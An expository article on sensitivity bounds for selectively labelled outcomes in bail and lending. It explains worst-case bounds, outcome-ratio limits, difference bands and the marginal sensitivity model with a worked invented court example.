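# Sensitivity bounds for selectively labelled outcomes in bail and credit decisions

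## How past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded

Courts and lenders use statistical risk tools to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or a borrower will default. These tools learn from past cases, and the past cases have a gap. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge released that defendant, and a lender finds out about default only if the loan went ahead. Such data have selective labels: they record an outcome only for people who received a favourable decision. ("Label" is the machine-learning term for the outcome that a model learns to predict.)

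An organisation that deploys a tool needs to know how it performs on everyone who comes before the court or applies for a loan, including people like those whom earlier decision makers refused bail or credit. Sensitivity bounds give a partial answer. The analyst assumes a limit on how much the outcome rate in unrecorded cases can differ from the rate in recorded ones, then calculates the range of performance compatible with that limit and the records. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) sets out a general version of this approach and applies it to personal loans at an Australian bank.

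The statistical problem is much older than its current name. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated a selected sample as a fault in the specification of a regression, and re-estimated a model of women's labour supply on that basis. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, asked what such a sample can establish without a model, and derived worst-case bounds, which assume nothing about the unseen outcomes beyond their possible range. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gave the problem its name, used bail as its example and proposed contraction, a method that uses differences among human decision makers to compare them with a model. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, point out that the same problem arises in hiring, insurance, tax auditing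 and wildlife protection, and prove that a special case of their own model is equivalent to Heckman's.

### From recorded features to a recorded outcome

Take an invented defendant: a man of 24, charged with theft, who missed a court date two years ago. The court's database holds these facts, and together they make up his recorded features, X. The judge has more to go on. She hears the man's lawyer and sees an employer who has come to vouch for him, and neither goes into the database. Then she decides. Write D = 1 if she releases him and D = 0 if she detains him. His true outcome, Y*, equals 1 if he would fail to appear after release and 0 if he would turn up. It has a value whichever way the judge decides. The database holds only the recorded outcome:

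Y = D × Y*

If the judge releases the defendant, D is 1 and the recorded outcome, Y, matches the true one. If she detains him, D is 0 and so Y is 0, whether or not he would have turned up in court.

A loan application has the same structure. For example, an applicant might want $10,000 for a used car. Her income, occupation and credit history are X, D is 1 if she gets the loan, and Y* is 1 if she would default on it. Without the loan she cannot default, so Y is again 0.

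A zero in the data can mean that someone met their obligation or that they never had the chance to break it. Court records contain both kinds. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) uses 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020. Only 0.01% of the defendants denied bail have a recorded failure to appear, typically because of an extreme event such as an escape or a death. A model that treats those zeros as actual court appearances learns that people who resemble detained defendants almost always come to court.

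Steging and Zbiegień compared five ways of handling detained defendants, whose records show a zero for failure to appear. An analyst can keep the zeros, which assumes that these defendants would have appeared in court, or change them all to failures, which assumes that none would have. The analyst can also drop the detained defendants, with or without giving more weight to released defendants whose features made release unlikely. The fifth option is to assign detained defendants the outcomes of the most similar released defendants. The choice among the five affected the models' predictions, sometimes more than the choice of model did. An analyst cannot tell from the records which option is right, because each depends on an assumption about what detained people would have done.

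Some authors avoid the ambiguous zero; *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024), for example, codes the unseen outcome as missing. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for two readings of an unseen outcome, either that everybody has an outcome and some stay hidden, or that a rejected person has none. Rambachan and colleagues take the first reading, the only one on which a statement such as "22% of all defendants would fail to appear" makes sense.

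Y* depends on what release would involve. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how a judge can choose among release without conditions, release with conditions such as supervision, money bail, and detention. A defendant might appear in court if released under supervision but not if released without it. Reducing these options to a D of 0 or 1 is a simplification, and it requires the analyst to specify which kind of release Y* refers to.

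### Lending selects twice

A loan is funded only if the bank makes an offer and the applicant accepts the terms, so D is 1 if both happen and 0 otherwise. If a bank makes offers to 60% of the applicants with some set of features and half of those accept (invented figures again), it will see outcomes for 30% of the applicants with those features.

In the Australian data that Rambachan and colleagues used, about one-third of 372,346 applications ended in a funded loan, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The other two-thirds include both applicants the bank refused and applicants who chose not to proceed. Applicants' own choices can leave most approved applications without a recorded repayment outcome. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a US online lending platform on which 14.7% of approved applicants accepted their offer.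 Group averages ranged from 13.4% for White applicants to 18.8% for Hispanic applicants.

That platform is a useful case because software made every approval and pricing decision, and the auditors had all the risk variables behind the lender's estimates. Little, if anything, that shaped the lender's decisions went unrecorded. But applicants' decisions can depend on information the lender lacks. Rambachan and colleagues give the example of an applicant who turns down a loan after getting an offer from a competitor, which the first bank's files would not show. They add that a researcher may understand the bank's offers well and still find applicants' decisions hard to reason about. The two kinds of decision can also select in opposite directions, since a loan officer's private doubts tend to leave riskier people unfunded, whereas a competitor's cheaper offers plausibly draw away safer ones.

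Money bail adds a similar second step in the courts. In the Pennsylvania records, some defendants did not pay their bail or paid only part of it. Most of them stayed in jail, and 99.3% of these cases ended in a court appearance. Steging and Zbiegień treat their outcomes as unknown too, although no judge had denied them bail.

### Outcome rates and the running example

The selected are people whose outcome the records show because they got release or a loan; the unselected are everyone else. For people with recorded features x, three quantities matter:

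- μ₁(x) = P(Y* = 1 | D = 1, X = x), the outcome rate among the selected.
- μ₀(x) = P(Y* = 1 | D = 0, X = x), the outcome rate among the unselected.
- π₁(x) = P(D = 1 | X = x), the selection probability. Its complement, π₀(x) = 1 − π₁(x), is the chance of going unselected.

Everyone with features x is either selected or unselected. The fraction of them who are selected and would fail is π₁(x) × μ₁(x), and the fraction who are unselected and would fail is π₀(x) × μ₀(x). Adding the two gives the outcome rate for the whole group, the share who would fail if all of them were free or funded:

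μ*(x) = π₁(x) × μ₁(x) + π₀(x) × μ₀(x)

Averaging μ*(x) over the population gives the overall outcome rate. The records supply every term needed for this calculation except μ₀(x), and more records of the same kind would not supply it.

Recorded outcomes can supply μ₁(x), the average outcome among selected people with features x, only if people with every combination of recorded features had some chance of selection. This condition is called overlap, and lenders with hard cut-offs violate it. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer lender. Of these, 53,367 became loans, and 8,644 of those loans defaulted. None of the 180,903 applications with a credit score below 660 led to a loan, so μ₁(x) is unavailable for nearly half the applicants.

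The following example uses invented figures and satisfies overlap. A court has 1,000 defendants, divided in its records into a low-risk and a high-risk stratum.

| Invented example | Defendants | Released | Failed to appear after release | μ₁ | Detained, outcome unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk stratum | 600 | 500 | 50 | 10% | 100 |
| High-risk stratum | 400 | 200 | 80 | 40% | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 130 | 18.6% | 300 |

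The simplest estimate of the outcome rate is 130 out of 700, or 18.6%. It does not account for judges releasing five in six low-risk defendants but only half of the high-risk ones. Low-risk defendants therefore make up 71% of those released but 60% of all defendants, which lowers the estimate.

An analyst can correct for that by assuming selection on observables, meaning that selected and unselected people with the same recorded features have the same outcome rate, or μ₀(x) = μ₁(x). Under this assumption, the 100 detained low-risk defendants would have produced 10 failures if released, and the 200 detained high-risk defendants 80. Adding the 130 recorded failures gives 220 out of 1,000, or 22.0%.

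The gap between 18.6% and 22.0% comes entirely from selection on a recorded feature, the stratum. The correction does nothing about unmeasured selection, which depends on information related to the outcome but absent from the records, such as the employer who came to vouch for the man of 24. Putting the table's figures into the formula isolates what is missing:

Overall outcome rate = 13% + 0.1 × μ₀(low) + 0.2 × μ₀(high)

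The 13% is the 130 recorded failures divided by all 1,000 defendants, and the weights 0.1 and 0.2 are the numbers detained in the low-risk and high-risk strata divided by the same total. Setting the two unknowns to 10% and 40% gives 22.0%, but other values fit the table equally well. If the judges had good private reasons to distrust the people they detained, perhaps 20 of those in the low-risk stratum and 120 of those in the high-risk stratum would have failed, for a true rate of 27.0%. If many of the detained were instead reliable people who could not pay money bail, the numbers might be 5 and 60, for a true rate of 19.5%. The 18.6% figure is right only if the detained would fail at the same overall rate as the released, even though two-thirds of the detained are in the high-risk stratum, compared with two-sevenths of the released.

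Unmeasured selection can reverse the apparent ranking of two groups by risk. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) describes a hypothetical court whose records include age but not sex. Judges release all the old defendants, who have a 10% risk of flight, and all the young women, who have a 5% risk. They detain the young men, who have a 20% risk and outnumber the young women four to one. Among released defendants, the young therefore appear safer than the old, at 5% against 10%. But the risk across all young defendants is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%, which is higher than the risk for the old. The paper calls this case extreme and says that in practice unmeasured selection may have little effect on policies based on such data.

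According to Manski, researchers almost universally assumed selection on observables until the early 1970s, and sharply questioned it only afterwards. They still usually rely on it when they want a single estimate rather than a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), for instance, obtains only partial results when a judge sees more than the records show, and obtains exact results by adding this assumption and overlap.

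### What the gap does to a tool's error rates

A risk tool gives each person a score, and the deployer flags everyone whose score reaches a threshold. Suppose the tool in the running example gives low-risk defendants a score of 10% and high-risk defendants 40%, and the court flags the high-risk group. Four measures describe how well this flagging works.

| Measure | Definition | Among the 700 released | Among all 1,000, assuming selection on observables |
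|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | Share flagged among people who would fail | 80/130 = 61.5% | 160/220 = 72.7% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged among people who would not fail | 120/570 = 21.1% | 240/780 = 30.8% |
| Precision | Share who would fail among people flagged | 80/200 = 40.0% | 160/400 = 40.0% |
| Calibration | Outcome rate among people with similar scores, set against those scores | 10% and 40%, matching the scores | 10% and 40%, matching the scores |

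The true positive rate, often called recall, differs by 11 percentage points between the columns, and the false positive rate by nearly 10. Both are calculated by grouping people by their true outcome, which is unknown for 300 defendants. Precision and calibration are calculated by grouping people by score, which the tool can give to everyone. They are the same in both columns only because of the failure rates assumed for detained defendants. If 120 of the detained high-risk defendants would have failed instead of 80, precision would be 200 out of 400, or 50%, and a score of 40% would understate the risk of the people who got it.

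### How a tool shapes its own next data

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the difficulty to the data coming from the same decision system that a new tool should improve. Once in use, the tool becomes part of that system. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 figure that over 60% of the US population lives in places that use risk assessment tools in criminal justice. Many court records therefore already reflect an earlier tool's advice.

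Suppose the court in the example follows its tool in every case, releasing all 600 low-risk defendants and detaining all 400 high-risk ones. If the low-risk defendants continue to fail at 10%, next year's records will contain 60 failures among 600 people. The recorded failure rate will drop from 18.6% to 10%, although no defendant has become more reliable. Overlap will also disappear, because the court releases no high-risk defendants. It will therefore have no new outcomes against which to check the score of 40%, and a version of the tool trained only on the new records would have no data on the high-risk stratum.

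Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, simulated this cycle with lending data from Taiwan, China and the United States. Their simulated bank trains a model on a random sample of customers. It then draws new applicants, accepts those the model predicts will repay, adds them to the data and retrains. The bank can correct the model when a borrower defaults, but it never learns that a rejected applicant would have repaid. Over successive rounds precision and recall improved while accuracy fell a little, so the model could easily have seemed to be getting better as its data became more lopsided. Filling in outcomes for rejected applicants, which lenders call reject inference, does not reliably fix this. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) cites a later finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that such methods can raise accuracy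 in a retraining cycle while recall collapses.

A decision can change the outcome itself, as well as whether it is recorded. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) treats this as a separate kind of feedback. For example, a lender that sees an applicant as risky may charge a higher interest rate, which can affect whether the borrower repays. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, measured such an effect using a 14-day cut-off in how scores count credit inquiries. One more counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. Default over the next two years rose by 3.2 percentage points among people who already had black marks on their credit record, but did not change among people with clean records. For the first group, Y* therefore depends partly on the scoring rule, and a lender that changes its score or its prices cannot assume that old default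 rates still apply, even for the borrowers it funded.

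## Bounding the unseen outcome rate with an outcome ratio

In the running example, the court's records leave two numbers open: the rates at which the 100 detained low-risk defendants and the 200 detained high-risk defendants would have failed to appear after release. An analyst who assumes nothing about these rates knows only that each lies between 0% and 100%. If none of the 300 would have failed, the 130 recorded failures are the only ones and the outcome rate is 13.0%. If all of them would have failed, there are 430 failures and the rate is 43.0%. These two figures are Manski's worst-case bounds. For people with recorded features x, the bounds are

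π₁(x) × μ₁(x) ≤ μ*(x) ≤ π₁(x) × μ₁(x) + π₀(x)

The left side sets μ₀(x) to 0 and the right side sets it to 1, so they differ by π₀(x), the share of people who were not selected. That share is one-sixth in the low-risk stratum, half in the high-risk stratum and 30% across the whole court.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) introduces the bounds with an example from Manski. Researchers interview a sample of homeless people and return six months later to learn who has found a home, but they can locate only some of the people they interviewed. To narrow the bounds, they would have to trace a larger share of the sample. Interviewing more people in the same way would not help, because a similar fraction would go missing. Similarly, a court would have to release a larger share of defendants to narrow the bounds.

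Worst-case bounds also need an outcome with a known minimum and maximum. Failure to appear has both, since it is either 0 or 1. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, points out that if an outcome has no maximum, the unseen average could be arbitrarily large, so the data give no upper bound.

Even with a 0-or-1 outcome, the interval can be too wide to use. The Australian bank funded about one-third of applications, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted, so the worst-case interval for the default rate across all applications runs from 0.7% to 67.3%. Manski recounts that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similarly cautious treatment of survey non-response in 1954, and that Cochran later played it down because the error figures were too large to be useful.

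Selection on observables is the opposite extreme. It sets μ₀(x) equal to μ₁(x) and yields a single figure, 22.0% in the example. But Manski thinks such assumptions are rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, and courts do not assign detention at random. Under what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. Much of the research on partial identification is a search for assumptions in what he calls the "vast middle ground" between the extremes, and a limit on the outcome ratio is one such assumption.

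### From ratio limits to an interval

The outcome ratio, r(x), is μ₀(x) divided by μ₁(x). The analyst chooses a lower ratio limit, Γmin, and an upper one, Γmax, and assumes that for every set of recorded features

Γmin × μ₁(x) ≤ μ₀(x) ≤ Γmax × μ₁(x)

With limits of 1 and 2, for example, detained defendants are at least as likely to fail to appear as released defendants with the same records, and at most twice as likely. The assumption restricts only the average difference in outcomes that remains after accounting for the recorded features, so the analyst does not have to describe what the judges saw or how they weighed it.

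To get an interval for μ*(x), start from the formula π₁(x) × μ₁(x) + π₀(x) × μ₀(x) and replace μ₀(x) with r(x) × μ₁(x). Since π₁(x) is 1 − π₀(x), the result simplifies to

μ*(x) = μ₁(x) × [1 + π₀(x) × (r(x) − 1)]

The right-hand side rises as r(x) rises, so its smallest and largest values occur at the ratio limits:

μ₁(x) × [1 + π₀(x) × (Γmin − 1)] ≤ μ*(x) ≤ μ₁(x) × [1 + π₀(x) × (Γmax − 1)]

Averaging over everyone then gives the bounds for the population. Write A for the population average of μ₁(x), which is the outcome rate under selection on observables. Write B for the population average of π₀(x) × μ₁(x), which is the part of A that unselected people contribute. The bounds are

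A + (Γmin − 1) × B ≤ overall outcome rate ≤ A + (Γmax − 1) × B

In the running example A is 22% and B is 9%. The same calculation is easier to follow in numbers of people. At equal rates the detained would add 90 failures, 10 from the low-risk stratum and 80 from the high-risk one. At r times those rates, the court's total would be

130 + 90r failures among 1,000 defendants

An analyst who thinks the ratio lies between 1/2 and 2 gets between 175 and 310 failures, or an outcome rate of 17.5% to 31.0%. If the analyst also assumes that judges did not, on average, detain the safer people within each stratum, the lower limit on the ratio rises to 1 and the outcome rate is between 22.0% and 31.0%.

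The ratio can differ between the two strata. Both alternative scenarios in Section 1 satisfy limits of 1/2 and 2. In the scenario with an outcome rate of 27.0%, the ratio is 2 in the low-risk stratum and 1.5 in the high-risk stratum. In the scenario with a rate of 19.5%, the ratios are 0.5 and 0.75. The overall rate reaches an end of the interval only when the ratio is at the same limit in every stratum.

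The limits are easy to misread because they apply to people with the same recorded features, not to the detained and released groups as a whole. If the ratio were 1 in both strata, the 300 detained defendants would fail at 30.0% overall, against 18.6% for the 700 released, because a larger share of the detained are in the high-risk stratum. The detained group would therefore be 1.6 times as risky even without unmeasured selection. With a ratio of 2 in both strata, it would be 3.2 times as risky. A belief that this court's detained defendants are, as a group, twice as risky as its released ones therefore implies an outcome ratio of only about 1.24.

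A ratio limit also causes problems where μ₁(x) is zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. Suppose a bank has made 40 loans to people with some set of features and none has defaulted. If their true default rate were zero, the assumption would imply that unfunded applicants with those features never default either, however large Γmax is. Agniel, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Vector incremental treatment effects*, use the same kind of limit to study several treatments given together. They describe the assumption as quite weak because some finite Γ is effectively guaranteed to satisfy it, but only if the recorded outcome rate stays above some positive minimum.

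### What makes the interval wide

Subtracting the lower bound from the upper one gives the width:

Width = (Γmax − Γmin) × B

With limits of 1/2 and 2, the width is 1.5 × 9%, or 13.5 percentage points. The analyst controls the first factor. The second depends on how many people went unselected and how often similar selected people failed, so the interval is widest when decision makers rejected many people whose records suggest high risk. In the example, the high-risk stratum holds 40% of the defendants but accounts for 80 of the 90 expected failures among the detained, and so for eight-ninths of the width. If the judges had released 300 high-risk defendants instead of 200, with the same 40% failure rate, B would fall to 5% and the width to 7.5 points.

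In lending, B tends to be small because defaults are rare. Suppose for simplicity that every application to the Australian bank had the average figures, a one-third chance of funding and a 2.0% default rate if funded. B is then two-thirds of 2.0%, or 1.3%, and limits of 1 and 2 give a default rate between 2.0% and 3.3%. The worst-case interval from the same figures ended at 67.3%. The improvement comes entirely from assuming that unfunded applicants default at most twice as often as similar funded ones, and an analyst who cannot defend that assumption cannot justify the narrower interval.

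Limits of 1/2 and 2 let the outcome rate rise further than it can fall, although they may look even-handed. In the example, halving the failure rate of the detained removes 45 failures from the total and doubling it adds 90, so the interval reaches 4.5 points below the 22.0% estimate and 9 points above it.

### Sharp bounds and the cap at 100%

Bounds are sharp if no valid argument from the same data and assumptions could narrow them. The bounds of 17.5% and 31.0% are sharp because the data and assumptions allow both of these rates and every rate in between. A rate of 25.0%, for instance, requires 130 + 90r = 250, which gives r = 1.33. A court whose detained defendants would fail at 1.33 times the released rate in each stratum would produce exactly the same records as the court in the example, and it would satisfy the ratio limits. The same reasoning applies to every other rate in the interval.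 Molinari proves that the worst-case bounds are sharp in a similar way, by giving the unseen people the lowest possible outcome and then the highest.

Bounds can be valid without being sharp. Molinari uses the term "outer region" for a set that contains every possible answer along with some impossible ones. In her example, an outcome can take any value from 0 to 3 and is recorded for two-thirds of the population. The recorded values are spread evenly over the range, so at least two-ninths of the population must have an outcome between 1 and 2. An analyst might calculate worst-case bounds on the share of people below each value and accept any distribution that satisfies them all. One such distribution has only one-ninth of the population between 1 and 2, which is impossible given the recorded values. The bounds are therefore not sharp for the distribution as a whole, even though each is sharp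 for its own value.

The ratio bounds also lose their sharpness when Γmax × μ₁(x) exceeds 1, unless the analyst caps the rate at 100%. With an upper limit of 3 on the ratio, the calculated limit on the failure rate for detained high-risk defendants is 3 × 40%, or 120%. Without the cap, the upper bound would be 130 + 270 = 400 failures, or 40.0%. With it, the detained high-risk defendants contribute at most 200 failures and the low-risk ones at most 30, so the upper bound is 36.0%. The uncapped figure is still a valid upper bound, but it allows outcome rates that could not occur.

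| Ratio limits | Total failures | Outcome rate | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (selection on observables) | 220 | 22.0% | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 220 to 310 | 22.0% to 31.0% | 9.0 |
| 1/2 and 2 | 175 to 310 | 17.5% to 31.0% | 13.5 |
| 1/3 and 3, with the cap | 160 to 360 | 16.0% to 36.0% | 20.0 |
| None (worst case) | 130 to 430 | 13.0% to 43.0% | 30.0 |

The cap takes effect at an upper limit of 2.5, where the high-risk rate reaches 100%. Above that, only the low-risk stratum can raise the upper bound, and the simple width formula no longer holds. At an upper limit of 10, the low-risk rate also reaches 100%, and the upper bound reaches its worst case of 43.0%. Agniel and colleagues include the cap in their assumption. Rambachan and colleagues' 2022 formulas omit it, which makes little difference for loans with a 2% default rate but can matter for bail, where failures are more common.

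### Counting failures or counting successes

A bank can describe the same loans by a 2% default rate or a 98% repayment rate. Doubling the default rate brings it to 4%, while halving the repayment rate brings it to 49%, so 51% of borrowers default. Both changes are a factor of two in the unfavourable direction, but the first adds two defaults for every hundred unfunded applicants and the second adds 49.

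The running example shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Released low-risk defendants appear in court 90% of the time and released high-risk defendants 60% of the time. Suppose the analyst applies limits of 1/2 and 2 to these appearance rates and caps the results at 100%. Detained low-risk defendants could then fail to appear between 0% and 55% of the time, and detained high-risk defendants between 0% and 70%. The overall failure rate would lie between 13.0% and 32.5%, compared with 17.5% to 31.0% when the same limits apply to failure rates. The lower bound is now the same as the worst-case lower bound, so the assumption does not tighten it.

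Agniel and colleagues trace this behaviour to the use of a ratio. Multiplying every outcome by a constant, as when a lender switches from dollars to cents, does not change the ratio of two averages, but adding a constant does. They conclude that values of Γ are comparable only between analyses that measure the outcome from the same starting point, and suggest using a natural floor where one exists, such as zero for costs. For bail or default, this advice does not determine whether to measure failures or successes, because both have a floor of zero.

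With limits of 1/2 and 2, counting failures always gives the narrower interval for a group in which failure is the rarer outcome. An analyst could therefore narrow the interval without new evidence by choosing which outcome to count. Saying that unselected people differ from selected ones "by at most a factor of two" means little until the analyst specifies the outcome. The analyst should choose the outcome for which there is evidence to support the limit. For example, an outside study that compares default rates supports a limit on the ratio of default rates, not on the ratio of repayment rates.

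An analyst can avoid the problem by limiting the odds ratio instead. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Doubling the odds of default raises a 2% default rate to 3.9%, which is the same change as halving the odds of repayment and lowering a 98% repayment rate to 96.1%. An odds ratio also needs no cap, because finite odds correspond to a probability below 100%. *Sensitivity analysis for principal ignorability violation* (2023) offers both ratios for a related problem, in which researchers know the average outcome of a mixed group but not the averages of its two subgroups. It also generalises the odds ratio to outcomes with any known minimum and maximum.

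The odds and rate scales nearly agree when the outcome is rare and differ more as it becomes common. Doubling the odds raises a 40% failure rate to 57%, while doubling the rate raises it to 80%, so for high-risk defendants a limit of 2 on the odds is a much stronger assumption than a limit of 2 on the rate. The marginal sensitivity model, which limits how strongly past decisions could depend on the true outcome, also uses odds.

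### A band on the difference between the two rates

A ratio is only one way to restrict the unseen rate. The more general form works with the difference between unselected and selected people who have the same recorded features:

δ(x) = μ₀(x) − μ₁(x)

Substituting μ₁(x) + δ(x) for μ₀(x) in the formula for the outcome rate gives

μ*(x) = μ₁(x) + π₀(x) × δ(x)

The first term is the estimate under selection on observables, and the second is the correction for unmeasured selection. If everyone with features x was selected, the correction is zero for any δ(x). The analyst specifies a lowest and a highest value of δ(x) for each set of features, and putting these into the formula gives the lower and upper bounds on μ*(x), respectively. These bounds are sharp for the same reason as before, provided the band keeps μ₀(x) between 0 and 1.

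| Assumption | Lowest δ(x) | Highest δ(x) | Outcome rate in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on observables | 0 | 0 | 22.0% |
| At most 10 points either way | −0.1 | 0.1 | 19.0% to 25.0% |
| Ratio limits of 1/2 and 2 | −0.5 × μ₁(x) | μ₁(x) | 17.5% to 31.0% |
| Worst case | −μ₁(x) | 1 − μ₁(x) | 13.0% to 43.0% |

For general ratio limits, the band runs from (Γmin − 1) × μ₁(x) to (Γmax − 1) × μ₁(x), with the upper end capped at 1 − μ₁(x). It widens as the recorded outcome rate rises. In the example, with limits of 1/2 and 2, the outcome rate for detained defendants can differ from the rate for released defendants by −5 to +10 percentage points in the low-risk group and by −20 to +40 points in the high-risk group.

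A band with the same width in percentage points for everyone stays the same whether the analyst codes failures or appearances as the outcome, since switching only reverses the sign of δ(x). But the width doesn't adjust to how common the outcome is. Ten points either way is a moderate allowance for defendants who fail to appear 40% of the time. For loans that default 2% of the time, it would allow unfunded applicants to default at 12%, six times the recorded rate, and its lower end would be a negative rate that the analyst would have to replace with zero.

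The band can also vary by group. Rambachan and colleagues suggest that an analyst might set separate limits for violent and non-violent charges in bail cases, or for different income or wealth brackets in lending. Suppose the analyst in the example thinks that private information matters more for high-risk defendants, and sets ratio limits of 1 and 1.5 in the low-risk stratum and 1 and 2 in the high-risk stratum. The detained would then account for at most 15 failures in the low-risk stratum and 160 in the high-risk stratum, and the upper bound would fall from 31.0% to 30.5%. The change is small because nearly all the uncertainty about the overall rate comes from high-risk defendants.

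Rambachan and colleagues introduced the difference band in 2022 as the "mean outcome sensitivity model", so named because it restricts average outcomes rather than individual ones. They described it as extending a method that Luedtke, Díaz and van der Laan proposed in 2015 for average treatment effects, by letting the limits depend on recorded features. Agniel and colleagues build on the same 2015 method. Earlier bail research had assumed that detained defendants would fail at a rate that was a known function of the rate among released defendants. For instance, fixing the ratio at 1.5 gives a single outcome rate of 26.5% in the running example. Ratio limits generalise that approach by allowing a range of ratios, an assumption that Rambachan called "direct imputation" in 2021.

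The 2022 version presented three ways to specify the band: ratio limits, limits set directly for each stratum, and limits derived from an instrumental variable, which is a source of variation in decisions that is unrelated to the outcome, such as the random assignment of cases to judges. The paper's illustration of ratio limits contains a slip that could mislead someone choosing them. It sets the limits at 2 and 3 but describes detained defendants as at least as risky as released ones and at most twice as risky. Under the paper's formula, limits of 2 and 3 make detained defendants two to three times as risky, and the description fits limits of 1 and 2.

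The main text of the later version develops its estimators under limits on the ratio, which it calls "nonparametric outcome bounds". "Nonparametric" here means that the analyst can estimate the rate μ₁(x) with a flexible method such as a random forest, without assuming a particular equation linking it to the recorded features. The analyst must still supply the limits Γmin and Γmax. Appendices extend the results to instrumental variables and to proxy outcomes, which are related outcomes that are also available for unselected people.

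## The marginal sensitivity model and other limits on hidden selection

Much of the research on unmeasured selection limits how strongly decisions could have depended on information missing from the records, rather than restricting outcomes as ratio limits do. Tan proposed a popular version, the marginal sensitivity model, in 2006. For a yes-or-no outcome, Bayes' rule converts this kind of limit into bounds on the unseen outcome rate, so the two approaches can be compared directly.

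### A limit on the odds of selection

The odds of selection for people with features x are π₁(x)/π₀(x). In the running example, judges released 200 high-risk defendants and detained 200, so the odds of release in that stratum are 1 to 1. In the low-risk stratum they are 5 to 1. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, call the probability of selection given x alone "nominal". The "true" probability also depends on the outcome, so nobody can calculate it from the records.

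The marginal sensitivity model limits the gap between the two. For some Λ of at least 1, and for both y = 1 and y = 0, it requires

1/Λ ≤ [P(D = 1 | x, Y* = y) / P(D = 0 | x, Y* = y)] ÷ [π₁(x) / π₀(x)] ≤ Λ

Under the marginal sensitivity model, learning whether a defendant would fail to appear changes the odds that a judge had released him by at most a factor of Λ. Setting Λ to 1 gives selection on observables. With Λ = 2, the odds of release in the high-risk stratum must lie between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, both for defendants who would fail to appear and for those who would appear, so judges must have released between one-third and two-thirds of each group. In the low-risk stratum, they must have released between 71% and 91% of each group.

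Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, define the model through unmeasured factors, U. They assume that U and the recorded features together account for any link between selection and outcome, and that conditioning on U as well as the recorded features would change the odds of selection by at most a factor of Λ. Their bounds are the same if U is the outcome itself, as in Tan's version.

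For courts, the choice of U affects what Λ means. Suppose that 200 of the high-risk defendants have an employer who will vouch for them, and that judges release all of these and detain the other 200. If U is the employer's presence, the odds of release are infinite for the first group and zero for the second, so no finite Λ is large enough. Suppose also that 80 of the released defendants and 140 of the detained ones would fail to appear. If U is the outcome, the odds of release are 80 to 140, or 0.57 to 1, for defendants who would fail to appear, and 120 to 60, or 2 to 1, for those who would appear. Both are within a factor of 2 of the overall odds of 1 to 1, so the model holds with Λ = 2. With this choice of U, judges can rely entirely on private information without making Λ large, provided that the information predicts the outcome only moderately well.

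### From selection odds to outcome rates

By Bayes' rule, for people with features x,

P(D = 1 | Y* = y) / P(D = 0 | Y* = y) = [P(Y* = y | D = 1) / P(Y* = y | D = 0)] × [π₁ / π₀]

Dividing both sides by π₁/π₀ leaves a ratio of outcome probabilities, which the model keeps between 1/Λ and Λ. For y = 1 this ratio is μ₁/μ₀, so

μ₁/Λ ≤ μ₀ ≤ Λμ₁

For y = 0 it is (1 − μ₁)/(1 − μ₀), so

1 − Λ(1 − μ₁) ≤ μ₀ ≤ 1 − (1 − μ₁)/Λ

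The model requires both, which gives

max(μ₁/Λ, 1 − Λ(1 − μ₁)) ≤ μ₀ ≤ min(Λμ₁, 1 − (1 − μ₁)/Λ)

The first pair of limits restricts the failure rate by ratios of 1/Λ and Λ, and the second pair restricts the appearance rate by the same ratios. With ratio limits alone, the interval depends on whether the analyst counts failures or appearances. The marginal sensitivity model avoids this by keeping only the overlap. With Λ = 2, the limits on the failure rate allow detained high-risk defendants to fail between 20% and 80% of the time, and the limits on the appearance rate allow 0% to 70%, so the overlap is 20% to 70%. For detained low-risk defendants, the overlap is 5% to 20%. Detained defendants would therefore add between 45 and 160 failures to the 130 recorded, for an outcome rate of 17.5% to 29.0%. The analyst doesn't need a separate cap at 100%, because the upper limit on failure from the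 second pair never exceeds 100%.

That second upper limit is the tighter one when Λμ₁ > 1 − (1 − μ₁)/Λ. Multiplying by Λ and collecting terms gives μ₁(Λ² − 1) > Λ − 1, or

μ₁ > 1/(1 + Λ)

With Λ = 2 the threshold is one-third, which lies between the failure rates of the two strata. The second lower limit binds only when μ₁ exceeds Λ/(1 + Λ), here two-thirds. An 80% failure rate among detained high-risk defendants is too high for the model. At that rate, 160 of them would fail and 40 would appear. Judges would then have released 120 and detained 40 of the high-risk defendants who would appear, which is odds of 3 to 1, and the model allows at most 2 to 1.

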